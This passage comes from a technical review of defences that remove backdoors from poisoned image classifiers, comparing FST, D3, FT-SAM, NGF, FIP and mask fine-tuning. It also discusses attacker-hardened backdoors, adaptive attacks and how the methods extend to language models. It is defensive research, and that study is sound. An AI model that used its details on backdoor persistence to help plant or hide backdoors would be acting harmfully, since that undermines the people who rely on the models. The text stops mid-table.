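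On CIFAR-10 with seven attacks, 10% poisoning and 5% trusted data, D3 had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.46% and clean accuracy of 91.93%, compared with 38.86% and 92.09% for plain fine-tuning. D3's average ASR was 0.10% on road signs and 2.98% on VGG19-BN. It also worked when the attacker shifted every class to the next one, with an average ASR of 1.14% over four attacks, so it doesn't depend on a single target class.

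Wei and colleagues provide less evidence at low poisoning rates than there is for FST. At a 1% poisoning rate, the lowest they tested, they report ASRs of 0.68% for BadNets, 0.24% for Blended and 1.28% for LF. Their supplement adds Adaptive-Blend, whose ASR fell from 67.11% to 1.24%.

The choice of λ is more worrying. For the Blended attack, increasing λ from 10 to 40 improved clean accuracy from 92.29% to 92.78% but also raised the ASR from 0.22% to 23.36%. A defender who can measure only accuracy would prefer the second model. Wei and colleagues recommend values between 10 and 100 for complex tasks, a range that includes the setting where this backdoor came back. Starting with a low λ and accepting the loss of accuracy would be safer.

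### Two descriptions of nearly the same push

Wei and colleagues call FST a special case of their framework: set ε to zero, select the head and use the negative inner product as the distance. Dividing the resulting objective by λ gives

clean loss + (1/λ)⟨w, w_original⟩

which is FST's objective with α = 1/λ. D3's default of 10 would correspond to α = 0.1, the value that Min and colleagues used for road signs.

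The usual distance is closely related too. If both heads have norm C, then

distance² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w_original⟩

so lowering the inner product and increasing the distance are the same thing. They don't push equally hard at every angle, however. The slope of FST's penalty is proportional to the sine of the angle between the heads, and that of D3's distance to the cosine of half the angle. As a share of the maximum:

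| Angle from the old head | FST's push | D3's push |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0° | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 |

This explains a difference that the special-case argument leaves out. FST begins with a random head, which in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost certainly near 90° from the old one, exactly where its penalty pushes hardest. Started from the old head, it would barely turn at first. D3 can start from the backdoored weights, because its push is strongest there. (At exactly 0° the distance has no defined gradient, so a batch with too high a clean loss, or something else, has to make the first move.)

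Min and colleagues attribute their method's success to the shift in features, while Wei and colleagues attribute theirs to escaping a region of weights where the backdoor loss is low. Both explanations could be true of the same repair. The head of a PreAct-ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 has only 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights, so moving it can hardly be the whole repair, and the extractor must be changing as well.

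One experiment favours the more general account. Wei and colleagues applied D3's push to one layer at a time, choosing ten layers from the first convolution to the head. The push removed the backdoors at every layer they tried, although accuracy fell more when they pushed the middle layers and held up best when they pushed the last three. So pushing the head is convenient but apparently not necessary. However, these models were trained with 10% poisoning, and by Min and colleagues' account the features aren't tangled at that rate. The same layer-by-layer test at 0.5% would be much more informative.

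*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that moving the weights further from their starting values helps remove backdoors. It found that plain fine-tuning could work better against the Blended attack when it used images the model had never seen, and suggests that such images push the weights further, though they didn't help in every case.

### Hardened backdoors and an outside test

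Wei and colleagues compared the two methods on backdoors that an attacker had prepared for fine-tuning. The attacker trains the model so that its weights lie in a flat region, where moving them a little barely changes the loss. A larger "budget" means a flatter region. The table gives the ASR in per cent:

| Backdoor and budget | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | Super-fine-tuning | FST | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
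| BadNets, 1 | 96.43 | 26.30 | 46.35 | 1.43 | 0.76 |
| BadNets, 3 | 95.60 | 71.24 | 73.15 | 4.01 | 1.24 |
| Blended, 1 | 99.73 | 71.80 | 88.68 | 3.56 | 0.14 |
| Blended, 3 | 99.78 | 82.17 | 95.23 | 12.64 | 2.74 |

D3 has the best result in every row, and the gap widens as the region gets flatter. In an earlier version of the paper, D3 also held a hardened WaNet backdoor to 1.48%, against 21.38% for plain fine-tuning. The comparison comes from D3's own inventors, who don't give the α they used for FST, so a better value might close some of the gap. FST still does far better here than plain fine-tuning.

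The super-fine-tuning column partly makes up for the lack of later tests of that schedule. It is hard to know how much weight to put on it because, according to the supplement, the method has no official code and the team did not compare against it directly. If the column is accurate, alternating high and low learning rates did worse than plain fine-tuning in all four rows. One reason could be that a small trusted set makes the first phase short.

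In May 2026, *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) reported an independent test of FST against six existing attacks on four datasets, at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, with clean data equal to 2% of the training set. The ASR ended at 5% or less in 67 of the 72 models, and the highest was 13.8%. A few of the backdoors had barely worked before FST, but most had started with an ASR above 90%. These results agree with FST's main result on low poisoning rates.

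FST preserved accuracy less reliably. It lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 points on the three CIFAR-10 models with WaveAttack, which hides its trigger in fine image detail, and by about four points on most of the Tiny ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues describe FST as having a sharpness-aware objective, which it doesn't, so their version may not exactly match the original. Their own new attack, built to withstand this kind of repair, still worked on between 31% and 100% of triggered images after FST.

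### Models without a classifier head

FE-tuning, FT-init and FST all assume that the defender can discard the model's head. For ten classes, a thousand images are enough to train a new one. A generative language model also ends in a linear layer, but that layer scores a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more. Replacing it with random weights would ruin the model's writing, and a small trusted set couldn't restore it. There is also no single target class whose weights encode the attack, since the attacker's response may use the same words as ordinary responses.

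D3 has a better chance of carrying over, because any network has weights that can move away from their starting values under a limit on the clean loss. The layer-by-layer results suggest that those weights needn't be in the head. On a vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, with 10% trusted data, D3 reduced the attack success rate to 0.29% for BadNets and 4.48% for Blended, compared with 5.89% and 18.56% for plain fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues also tested D3 on two text datasets against a backdoor triggered by sentence structure. Its success rate fell from 88.93% to 1.35% on one and from 96.68% to 1.23% on the other, with at most one point of accuracy lost. But those models classify reviews and news stories, so they still have an ordinary head, and the results are not evidence about models that generate text.

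*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies the idea of changing particular directions in the weights to models that describe images in words, without involving a classifier head. It breaks each weight matrix into its main directions and removes those that the backdoor appears to have taken over. The method worked whether the attacker had fine-tuned a small adapter, the adapter and the vision encoder, or the whole model. Against an attacker who knew the defence, the defender had to lower the angle threshold from 50° to 20°. A real defender wouldn't know they faced such an attacker, so they wouldn't know to lower it.

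## Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning keeps the old head and the ordinary loss on clean images, but computes each gradient at a nearby set of weights where the model's loss is higher. FST and D3 instead add a penalty that pushes chosen weights away from their old values. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues used the sharpness-aware approach in a repair method called FT-SAM. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for plain fine-tuning. FT-SAM did much worse in a re-test on lightly poisoned models later that year.

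### A gradient from a worse point

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, began as a way to help ordinary networks do better on new data. Near a flat minimum of the loss, small changes to the weights barely matter. Near a sharp one, they raise the loss quickly. SAM steers training towards flat minima by minimising the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over w the largest L(w + ε), where ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

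Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so SAM uses a straight-line approximation. If g is the gradient at w, then

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε · g

Among all changes of length ρ, the one that points along g makes the last term largest:

ε = ρ g / ‖g‖

A training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of trusted images and compute g at the current weights.
2. Add ε to the weights, which moves them uphill.
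3. Compute a second gradient at this worse point, on the same batch.
4. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary step with the second gradient.

The uphill move is temporary, and only the second gradient has a lasting effect.

The division by ‖g‖ matters because g can be tiny on familiar images. A gradient of (0.001, 0.001) gives the same ε as a gradient of (0.1, 0.1). The weights always move the full distance ρ uphill, so the gradient computed there can be large even if g was close to zero.

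SAM can weaken a backdoor only through weights that also affect the model's output on clean images. In the first toy model, clean images give no gradient for the weight v, whatever the values of the other weights, so SAM's second gradient for v is also zero.

### Larger moves for larger weights

Ordinary SAM treats a change of 0.1 the same whether the weight is 4 or 0.5. FT-SAM instead divides each change by the absolute value of its weight. The limit on the changes ε becomes ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ, where T is the diagonal matrix of those absolute values.

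To solve this version, write ε = Tu. The limit is then ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, and the approximation becomes

L(w + Tu) ≈ L(w) + u · Tg

This is the original problem with Tg in place of g, so the best u is ρTg / ‖Tg‖. Multiplying by T gives

ε = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖

If two weights are 4 and 0.5, each with a gradient of 0.1, and ρ = 0.1, ordinary SAM moves both by 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.141, or about 0.071. For FT-SAM, Tg is (0.4, 0.05), with a length of 0.403, and T²g is (1.6, 0.025). FT-SAM therefore moves the weights by about 0.397 and 0.006, so the first weight, which is eight times as large as the second, moves 64 times as far.

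The effect on the permanent step depends on how the loss curves. Suppose that it has a second derivative of 2 for each weight and that the weights don't interact. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step looks like this:

| Method | Temporary move | Gradient used for the step | Permanent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | None | 0.100 and 0.100 | 0.0010 and 0.0010 |
| SAM | 0.071 and 0.071 | 0.241 and 0.241 | 0.0024 and 0.0024 |
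| FT-SAM | 0.397 and 0.006 | 0.894 and 0.112 | 0.0089 and 0.0011 |

FT-SAM changes the large weight almost nine times as much as plain fine-tuning does, and the small weight by about the same amount.

For CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues set ρ to 2. That is 20 times the 0.1 in this example, but the limit covers all the weights together. If the change is spread evenly over 11 million weights, each one can change by about 0.06%.

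### Do backdoors use large weights?

Zhu and colleagues chose T because, across their ten attacks, neurons with larger weight norms tended to respond more strongly to the trigger. They suggest that large weights let the trigger's features override the normal ones. FT-SAM lowered the norms overall and changed the largest ones most, while plain fine-tuning barely altered them.

If a backdoor used neurons of ordinary size, T would not single them out, and FT-SAM would act on them only as strongly as on other neurons of the same size. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists both FT-SAM and FST among the defences that never identify backdoor neurons.

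An ablation suggests that removing T would make the method only slightly worse. When Zhu and colleagues removed T and lowered ρ to 0.5, the average ASR was 4.19%, compared with 2.47% for the full method, and clean accuracy was 91.01% instead of 92.10%. Nearly all of the improvement over plain fine-tuning therefore comes from ordinary SAM. T helped most against the Trojan attack, where it reduced the ASR from 14.02% to 4.12%. Against the Blended attack, the defense worked slightly better without T.

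An attacker probably couldn't avoid T just by making the backdoor's weights smaller. FT-SAM temporarily changes each weight by a fraction of its value proportional to |weight × gradient|. In a network with the common ReLU activation, halving a neuron's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. The gradients of the incoming weights double and those of the outgoing weights halve, so the fractions stay the same.

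Zhu and colleagues also tried penalizing large norms directly, which should work if the norms are the whole problem. They added γ‖w‖² to the loss. At γ = 0.005, the penalty reduced the attack success rate to 7.73% for Blended but only to 33.13% for LF. Doubling γ lowered LF to 13.59%, with clean accuracy between about 89% and 92% across six attacks. At γ = 0.05, accuracy fell below 50% in every model.

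Unlike SAM, this penalty acts on the toy weight v. With momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, a γ of 0.005 would shrink v to about 37% of its original size in 1,000 steps. But the penalty also shrinks useful weights, so a small trusted set has to provide enough gradient to maintain them.

### Results at a 10% poisoning rate

On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced the success rate of all ten attacks to below 5%. Plain fine-tuning had barely weakened three of them, but FT-SAM reduced LF to 3.81%, SSBA to 2.80% and Blended to 4.91%. Average clean accuracy was slightly higher than after plain fine-tuning.

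The results on Tiny ImageNet were just as strong for ASR but came at a higher price. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent:

| Attack | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 56.12 / 99.90 | 55.56 / 0.44 | 51.91 / 0.21 |
| BadNets, every class shifted | 55.99 / 27.81 | 55.04 / 22.28 | 52.24 / 2.09 |
| Blended | 55.53 / 97.57 | 54.74 / 87.18 | 50.81 / 1.03 |
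| Input-aware | 57.67 / 99.19 | 57.86 / 0.68 | 52.69 / 1.01 |
| LF | 55.21 / 98.51 | 54.53 / 94.14 | 51.30 / 3.58 |
| SSBA | 55.97 / 97.69 | 55.17 / 92.08 | 51.87 / 0.38 |
| Trojan | 56.48 / 99.97 | 55.70 / 37.11 | 52.28 / 0.21 |
| WaNet | 57.81 / 96.50 | 57.37 / 0.18 | 54.32 / 0.79 |
| **Average** | **56.35 / 89.64** | **55.75 / 41.76** | **52.18 / 1.16** |

Accuracy falls by about four points, which Zhu and colleagues call slight but which is roughly one in fourteen of the images that the model used to get right. For three of the backdoors, plain fine-tuning cut the ASR below 1% and kept three to five points more accuracy. A defender without the trigger couldn't tell which models those were, so they would have to accept the loss on all of them.

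FT-SAM also reduced the average ASR on the road signs to 0.57%, and it worked on the VGG19-BN network. For BadNets on Tiny ImageNet with VGG19-BN, the ASR was 0.14% after FT-SAM, compared with 99.45% after plain fine-tuning.

With PreAct-ResNet18, these experiments set ρ to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for the other two datasets. With VGG19-BN, they set it to 6 for all three datasets. In a test of four attacks on CIFAR-10, values from 1 to 8 all gave some protection, but the smaller ones could leave part of a complex backdoor in place. Someone with an unfamiliar network and no trigger to test it with would have to guess the right value of ρ.

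Pruning suspicious neurons before applying FT-SAM doesn't seem to help. When Zhu and colleagues used FT-SAM as the second stage of fine-pruning, the label-consistent attack still succeeded 33.76% of the time, compared with 3.52% after FT-SAM without pruning.

Each SAM step needs two gradients instead of one, so fine-tuning should take roughly twice as long. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) measured a smaller increase on CIFAR-10, from 78.1 seconds for plain fine-tuning to 116.3 seconds for SAM. The extra time hardly matters for a network of this size.

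### A re-test with lightly poisoned models

Min and colleagues used sharpness-aware fine-tuning as one of the baselines for FST. Zhu and colleagues hadn't yet released their code, so Min and colleagues wrote a simplified version that replaces the ordinary optimiser with SAM. This version left an average ASR of 22.09% on CIFAR-10, 22.68% on the road signs and 58.47% on Tiny ImageNet.

The averages hide a wide spread. On CIFAR-10, SSBA and WaNet never exceeded 3%, while the label-consistent attack at 0.5% poisoning still worked on 84.37% of triggered images. On the road signs, Blended, SSBA and Adaptive-Blend account for nearly all of the remaining attack success. Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.07%, about two points below the unrepaired models. (The paper prints 90.07%, which doesn't match its own rows.)

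Lower poisoning rates are the obvious explanation, but they account for only part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues also tested FT-SAM at 5% and 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, with average ASRs of 3.91% and 3.21% over their ten attacks. Six attacks appear in both studies. Their average ASR before and after repair was:

| Poisoning rate | Zhu and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% → 3.6% | 98.8% → 11.5% |
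| 1% | 78.8% → 2.8% | 89.9% → 14.5% |
| 0.5% | Not tested | 75.5% → 36.9% |

The worst results come from a poisoning rate that only Min and colleagues tested. At the two rates both groups tested, Min and colleagues' remaining ASR is still three to five times as high as Zhu and colleagues'. Zhu and colleagues' figures don't show how much harder a backdoor is to remove when less of the data is poisoned, because the plain fine-tuning column in their 1% table is identical to the one in their 5% table.

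The simplified code is an unlikely cause. Even if Min and colleagues left out T, the ablation suggests that the omission would raise the ASR at 10% poisoning by only a point or two. They probably kept it, since they used ρ = 8 on CIFAR-10, while Zhu and colleagues, without T, had to reduce ρ to 0.5 to preserve accuracy. Min and colleagues also didn't weaken the method by choosing too small a ρ, since they raised it from the original value of 2 because that didn't remove enough of the backdoors.

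The trusted data are also unlikely to be the cause. Zhu and colleagues got good results with only 500 images, and the re-test used images the model hadn't seen, which should have helped if anything.

Differences in the backdoors look like a better explanation. At 1% poisoning, BadNets and Blended each worked on about 74% of triggered images in Zhu and colleagues' unrepaired models, compared with 100% and 98% in Min and colleagues'. For Blended, the stronger pattern in the re-test could explain part of the difference. That can't explain the difference for BadNets, because both groups used the same poisoning rate and stamped a small patch in a corner.

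The learning rate of the original training may also matter, because a higher rate keeps training from settling in sharper minima. Most of Min and colleagues' models started at ten times Zhu and colleagues' rate, so they may already have been in flatter regions, where SAM helps less. The exception was WaNet, which they trained at 0.01 because the higher rate broke the attack, and SAM then removed the backdoor almost completely. But WaNet is easy to remove in most studies, and learning rates usually fall during training, so this evidence is only suggestive. Training the same backdoor at both rates and then running the same repair would test the idea with little compute.

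The Tiny ImageNet figure isn't really a re-test of the results in the table above. Min and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Swin Transformer for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, while Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller network for 100 epochs at 0.01. Adjusted for batch size, the learning rates summed over the Tiny ImageNet run come to about a sixth of the original total. A longer run or a higher rate might have removed more of the backdoors. But FST nearly eliminated the same backdoors in even fewer epochs at the same rate, so the short run does little to excuse the weaker result if the defender can replace the network's head, as FST does.

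### Are backdoored minima sharper?

A backdoored model has to fit both clean and poisoned data, and Karim and colleagues propose that this leaves it in a sharper minimum than a clean model. If so, moving it to a flatter minimum should remove the backdoor.

They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss. This is the curvature in the steepest direction. A clean CIFAR-10 model had a value of 20.1, while backdoored ones were far higher. The table gives the curvature, with the ASR in brackets:

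| Model | BadNets | Blended | Trojan | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 573.8 (100%) | 715.5 (100%) | 616.3 (100%) | 564.2 (100%) |
| Head fine-tuned | 556.1 (98.27%) | 541.7 (97.29%) | 613.0 (96.25%) | 446.5 (93.58%) |
| All layers fine-tuned | 4.42 (4.87%) | 4.65 (4.77%) | 3.41 (3.78%) | 2.34 (4.73%) |

Moving the weights by 0.05 in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by about 0.89 (½ × 715.5 × 0.05²) when the curvature is 715.5, and by about 0.03 when it is 20.1.

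This pattern doesn't show that flattening the minimum removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning all the layers changed the models a lot and lowered accuracy by four to seven points, so many other properties could have changed along with the ASR. A model also doesn't need to be as flat as the repaired ones to be free of a backdoor, since the clean model has a curvature of 20, much higher than theirs.

The hardened backdoors described earlier were deliberately placed in flat regions of the loss landscape, so a backdoor doesn't need a sharp minimum to work.

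*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, adds a theorem. It assumes limits on how quickly the gradients can change, L_c for clean examples and L_b for poisoned ones, and concludes that the backdoored model's overall loss has the larger limit, L_b. But these are upper limits, and a loss with a higher limit can still be flatter where training ends, so the theorem is consistent with the measurements but can't replace them.

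### Natural gradients for one layer

The 2023 paper uses the sharpness idea to repair a model by changing only its last layer. Ordinary gradient descent on that layer barely weakened the backdoors, as the table shows. Natural gradient fine-tuning, or NGF, changes the step to

new weights = old weights − learning rate × F⁻¹ × gradient

where F is the Fisher information matrix. For each trusted image, take the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, and multiply it by itself to make a matrix. F is the average of these matrices. Its entries are large for weights that strongly affect predictions on clean images and small for weights that hardly affect them. Multiplying by the inverse makes steps shorter for the first kind and longer for the second.

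The two-neuron model shows why this could help. The weak feature that carries the backdoor is about a tenth as large as the strong one, and so is the gradient on its weight. The matching entry in F depends on the square of the feature, so it is about a hundredth as large. If we ignore interactions, dividing the gradient by this entry makes the step for the weak feature's weight about ten times as long as the step for the strong feature's.

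NGF also adds a penalty for moving weights that matter to clean predictions:

(η/2) × sum over weights of Fᵢᵢ × (new weight − old weight)²

Here η sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢᵢ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of F, computed once before the repair. In the BadNets test, the penalty raised accuracy from 87.65% to 88.32% and barely changed the ASR.

Working on one layer makes F small enough to handle. The CIFAR-10 head has 5,120 weights, so F is a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix. Karim and colleagues define F as an average of 500 rank-one matrices, one for each trusted image, so its rank is at most 500 and it has no exact inverse. An implementation has to approximate the inverse.

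They say that ordinary gradient descent fails on one layer because small networks have more bad local minima. That can't be right for a linear head on fixed features. With the usual loss, this problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima to get stuck in. Slow progress is a better explanation, and one of their own experiments supports it. They ran ordinary head-only fine-tuning for 2,500 epochs instead of 100. Blended fell to 7.13% and SIG to 0.26%, although BadNets was still at 82.34%. These are the averages over seven attacks:

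| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only, ordinary gradient, 2,500 epochs | 88.81% | 47.33% | 907.5 s |
| All layers, ordinary gradient | 85.35% | 6.97% | 78.1 s |
| All layers, SAM | 85.71% | 5.92% | 116.3 s |
| Head only, NGF | 87.60% | 4.54% | 38.3 s |
| All layers, NGF | 88.02% | 3.66% | 173.2 s |

SAM makes little difference in this table because plain fine-tuning already works. That is surprising for Blended, whose success rate fell to 4.77% after plain fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues used the same dataset, network design, poisoning rate, repair settings and amount of trusted data, but the backdoor survived with a success rate of 87.98%. Accuracy fell by little more than a point in their run and by 6.5 points in Karim and colleagues', so fine-tuning evidently changed the latter model much more. Until someone finds out why, these experiments provide little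 evidence about whether SAM helps when plain fine-tuning fails.

Min and colleagues also re-tested NGF with its official code and found an average ASR of 15.00% on CIFAR-10, 21.47% on road signs and 45.39% on Tiny ImageNet. NGF did better than their version of SAM on all three, though it still left many working backdoors. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about a percentage point lower than SAM's.

At 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, linear probing left BadNets with a 100% attack success rate, but NGF reduced it to 6.69% and reduced Blended to 10.73%. If the code freezes the feature extractor as the paper describes, a suitable head can separate most of these triggered images from the target class and still classify clean images well, so their features must be less tangled than the t-SNE plot suggests. They may still be close enough that a head trained by ordinary gradient descent fails to separate them,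 as FT-init's failures indicate. Real tangling is more likely with the label-consistent attack, which NGF left at 59.08%.

### Penalising curvature directly

The group's 2024 method, Fisher-information-guided purification or FIP, adds sharpness to the loss itself. Computing the largest curvature at every step would be too expensive, so FIP replaces it with a quantity that is easier to calculate:

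largest eigenvalue of H ≤ trace of H ≈ trace of F

H is the Hessian, and its trace is the sum of its eigenvalues. The inequality holds when none of them is negative, as at a minimum. The trace of F is simply the average squared length of the gradient on a single clean example. FIP therefore minimises

clean loss + η_F × trace of F + (η_r/2) × the penalty for moving important weights

The last term has the same form as in NGF but covers the whole network. Like SAM, the trace term does not affect the toy weight v.

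A faster version splits each layer's weight matrix into fixed directions, each scaled by a number called a singular value, and trains only the singular values. A layer with 256 output channels, 128 input channels and 5 by 5 filters has 819,200 weights but 256 singular values. On CIFAR-10, this cut the repair time from 91.7 seconds to 20.8, plus 3.6 seconds to find the directions.

In Karim and colleagues' comparison, FIP's main advantage over FT-SAM was a smaller loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 14 attacks at 10% poisoning, the average ASR was about 3.5% after FIP and 5.0% after FT-SAM, and accuracy fell by 2.28 and 4.53 points, respectively. On the full ImageNet, with 5% poisoning, both methods lowered the ASR by about 95 points, while accuracy fell by 2.40 points with FIP and 4.24 with FT-SAM. The ImageNet result is useful support for FT-SAM because it comes from a competing group and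 a harder dataset than Zhu and colleagues used, but it doesn't cover the low poisoning rates at which Min and colleagues saw FT-SAM fail.

FIP's ablation weakens the case for sharpness as the cause. Fine-tuning the strengths removed most of each backdoor even without the trace term, which penalizes curvature. The average ASR over eight attacks was 4.6% without that term and 1.5% with it. The other term mainly protects accuracy, which fell by about 2.5 points more when that term was removed.

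The two papers also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. For BadNets, Blended, Trojan and Input-aware, the curvature and ASR reported for FIP in 2024 match those reported for NGF in 2023 to the last digit. The methods change different weights, so they are very unlikely to produce identical results. These figures should count as one set of measurements at most.

An attacker who knows about FIP could train the backdoored model with the same penalty, so that it starts out flat. Karim and colleagues tried this with BadNets. The strongest penalty reduced the attack's success to 76.04% before any repair, and FIP then lowered it to 6.95%. Without the attacker's penalty, the final success rate was 1.86%, so flattening the model helped the backdoor survive only slightly. The repair also reduced accuracy more, to 85.73% instead of 89.32%.

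### Language models and recent work

The closest test on language, from the FIP paper, uses machine translation from English to German. Certain trigger words make the model produce a completely different sentence. The metric is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. For triggered inputs, a high score means the model produces the attacker's sentence. FT-SAM lowered that score from 99.2 to 6.1 and FIP lowered it to 3.0, while the score for ordinary translations fell only from 27.0 to 26.2 and 26.6, respectively.

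This is encouraging, but the defender had 10% of the data as trusted examples and also trained on altered inputs, with words deleted or sentences paraphrased. The comparison doesn't include plain fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the sharpness methods added. The model was a translation network that predates large chat models, and the attacker had poisoned 10% of its data.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) trains pairs of clean and faulty models to test whether sharpness measures can distinguish them. The faulty models include ResNet-18 models with 1% BadNets poisoning, models subjected to an attack that accounts for sharpness, and small GPT-2-style language models. This comparison tests whether backdoors affect curvature, but not whether reducing curvature removes them.

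*Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a less compute-intensive form of SAM to RoBERTa and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but it covers ordinary language tasks, not backdoors. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of sharpness-aware backdoor removal in a large language model. Unlike FST, SAM needs no classifier head, so the test would require only a model with a known backdoor and a plain fine-tuning run for comparison.

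## How much trusted data is needed, and where it can come from

Researchers usually give the amount of trusted data as a share of the training set, which makes very different amounts look alike. In images, with the average number per class in brackets, the common shares come to:

| Training set | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 500 (50) | 1,000 (100) | 2,500 (250) |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 500 (5) | 1,000 (10) | 2,500 (25) |
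| German road signs, 43 classes | 392 (9) | 784 (18) | 1,960 (46) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 1,000 (5) | 2,000 (10) | 5,000 (25) |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 12,800 (13) | 25,600 (26) | 64,000 (64) |

The number of clean images per class is a better guide than the percentage of the training set. Min and colleagues used 2% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and the road signs, but 5% for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet because they expected a smaller set to hurt accuracy. The 5% still came to only 25 images per class, compared with 100 for CIFAR-10.

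### Fewer images mostly cost accuracy

Zhu and colleagues varied the amount of trusted data for plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM, using their ten CIFAR-10 attacks at 10% poisoning. The averages, in per cent:

| Trusted images | Plain fine-tuning: accuracy | ASR | FT-SAM: accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.24 | 33.26 | 92.46 | 2.29 |
| 2,500 | 91.83 | 38.81 | 92.10 | 2.47 |
| 500 | 91.12 | 48.30 | 90.38 | 2.18 |

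FT-SAM removed the backdoors as well with 500 images as with 5,000, but with 500 its accuracy was two points lower. Plain fine-tuning lost only about one point of accuracy with the smaller set, but more of the backdoors survived. Even with 5,000 images, plain fine-tuning left Blended, LF and SSBA with ASRs above 65%.

The averages obscure some odd results. After plain fine-tuning, the Trojan backdoor's ASR was 99.61% with 5,000 images, 35.50% with 2,500 and 99.70% with 500. More data should not restore a backdoor, so a single run of plain fine-tuning is not a reliable way to choose a sample size.

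Min and colleagues used even less data with FST, reducing the trusted set from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to 50, about five per class, while the overall ASR stayed below 2%. They credit the head's fixed norm, which narrows the set of possible solutions. Fifty images fit in a single batch of 128, so ten epochs would give ten steps instead of 80, and anyone copying their recipe would probably need more epochs.

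Scarce data hurts accuracy before it hurts removal, probably because a few images barely constrain the weights. Ten images with ten class scores each give only 100 numbers to match, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Many weight settings classify those ten images correctly but get everything else wrong. Large weight changes can easily disrupt a backdoor, but the repair needs clean examples to detect damage to the model's other abilities. Models without a backdoor lose accuracy in the same way, as the fine-pruning test on a clean model showed.

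### Training masks instead of weights

One way to limit overfitting is to train fewer parameters. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) introduced neural mask fine-tuning (NFT), which keeps the original weights fixed and multiplies all of a neuron's incoming weights by one trainable number, the neuron's mask. A PreAct-ResNet18 has fewer than 5,000 convolutional filters, so NFT trains at most about 5,000 parameters instead of 11 million.

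NFT minimises

MixUp loss + (0.0005 / n) × sum over masks of |1 − m|

where m is a mask and n is the number of trusted images per class. All masks start at 1, which reproduces the backdoored model exactly. They can fall but never rise above 1, so the repair can turn neurons down but not up.

Each layer also has a floor of α × e^(−β × layer number). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, which gave the lowest ASR in one of the group's tests, the floor is 0.29 in the second layer and 0.07 in the fifth. Deeper layers can therefore change more. NFT doesn't change the first layer or the biases.

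The second term of the loss is the mask regulariser, which penalises every departure from the original model. Dividing it by n makes it strongest when data is scarcest. With 50 images per class, it has a fiftieth of the weight it has with one image per class.

MixUp is a way to make new training examples by averaging old ones. It draws two trusted images and a random number λ between 0 and 1, then computes

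new image = λ × first image + (1 − λ) × second image

new label = λ × first label + (1 − λ) × second label

With λ = 0.7, a truck and a bird become a truck with a ghostly bird over it, labelled 70% truck and 30% bird.

Karim and colleagues chose MixUp as a substitute for training on trusted images that have the trigger added but keep their correct labels. That training would teach the model to ignore the trigger, but the defender can't do it because they don't have the trigger. The group proves that, for a two-class network, the MixUp loss is an upper bound on the loss from that ideal training, as long as the trigger is smaller than some size ε.

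The condition takes away most of the theorem's force. In the networks that the proof covers, the score f(x) equals ∇f(x) · x, and it follows that

ε ≤ (average of 1 − λ) × the smallest value of |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

If the model were linear around an image, the ratio on the right would be the distance from that image to the decision boundary. So the theorem covers only triggers too small to change the label under this linear approximation, but a working trigger does change the label. The proof also assumes that the model's gradient at the trigger is no larger than its gradient at the image, which a strong backdoor could easily violate.

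When MixUp averages two images without a trigger, the result has no trigger either, so t is still 0 and the toy weight v gets no gradient, as with SAM.

MixUp is, however, well suited to countering Blended. Like the attack, it adds a second picture to an image, but it gives most of the label to the dominant picture. When Karim and colleagues replaced MixUp with CutMix, AugMix or Cutout, three other common ways of altering images, Blended kept an ASR of at least 99.58%, compared with 0.31% with MixUp. On BadNets, the same replacements reduced the ASR to between 5% and 8%.

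### One image per class

NFT reportedly needs only ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class, to remove a backdoor. The table averages the results for three attacks: Input-aware, WaNet and LIRA. Before the repair, the attacked models had an average accuracy of 92.32% and an average attack success rate (ASR) of 99.30%.

| Repair | 10 images: accuracy | ASR | 100 images: accuracy | ASR |
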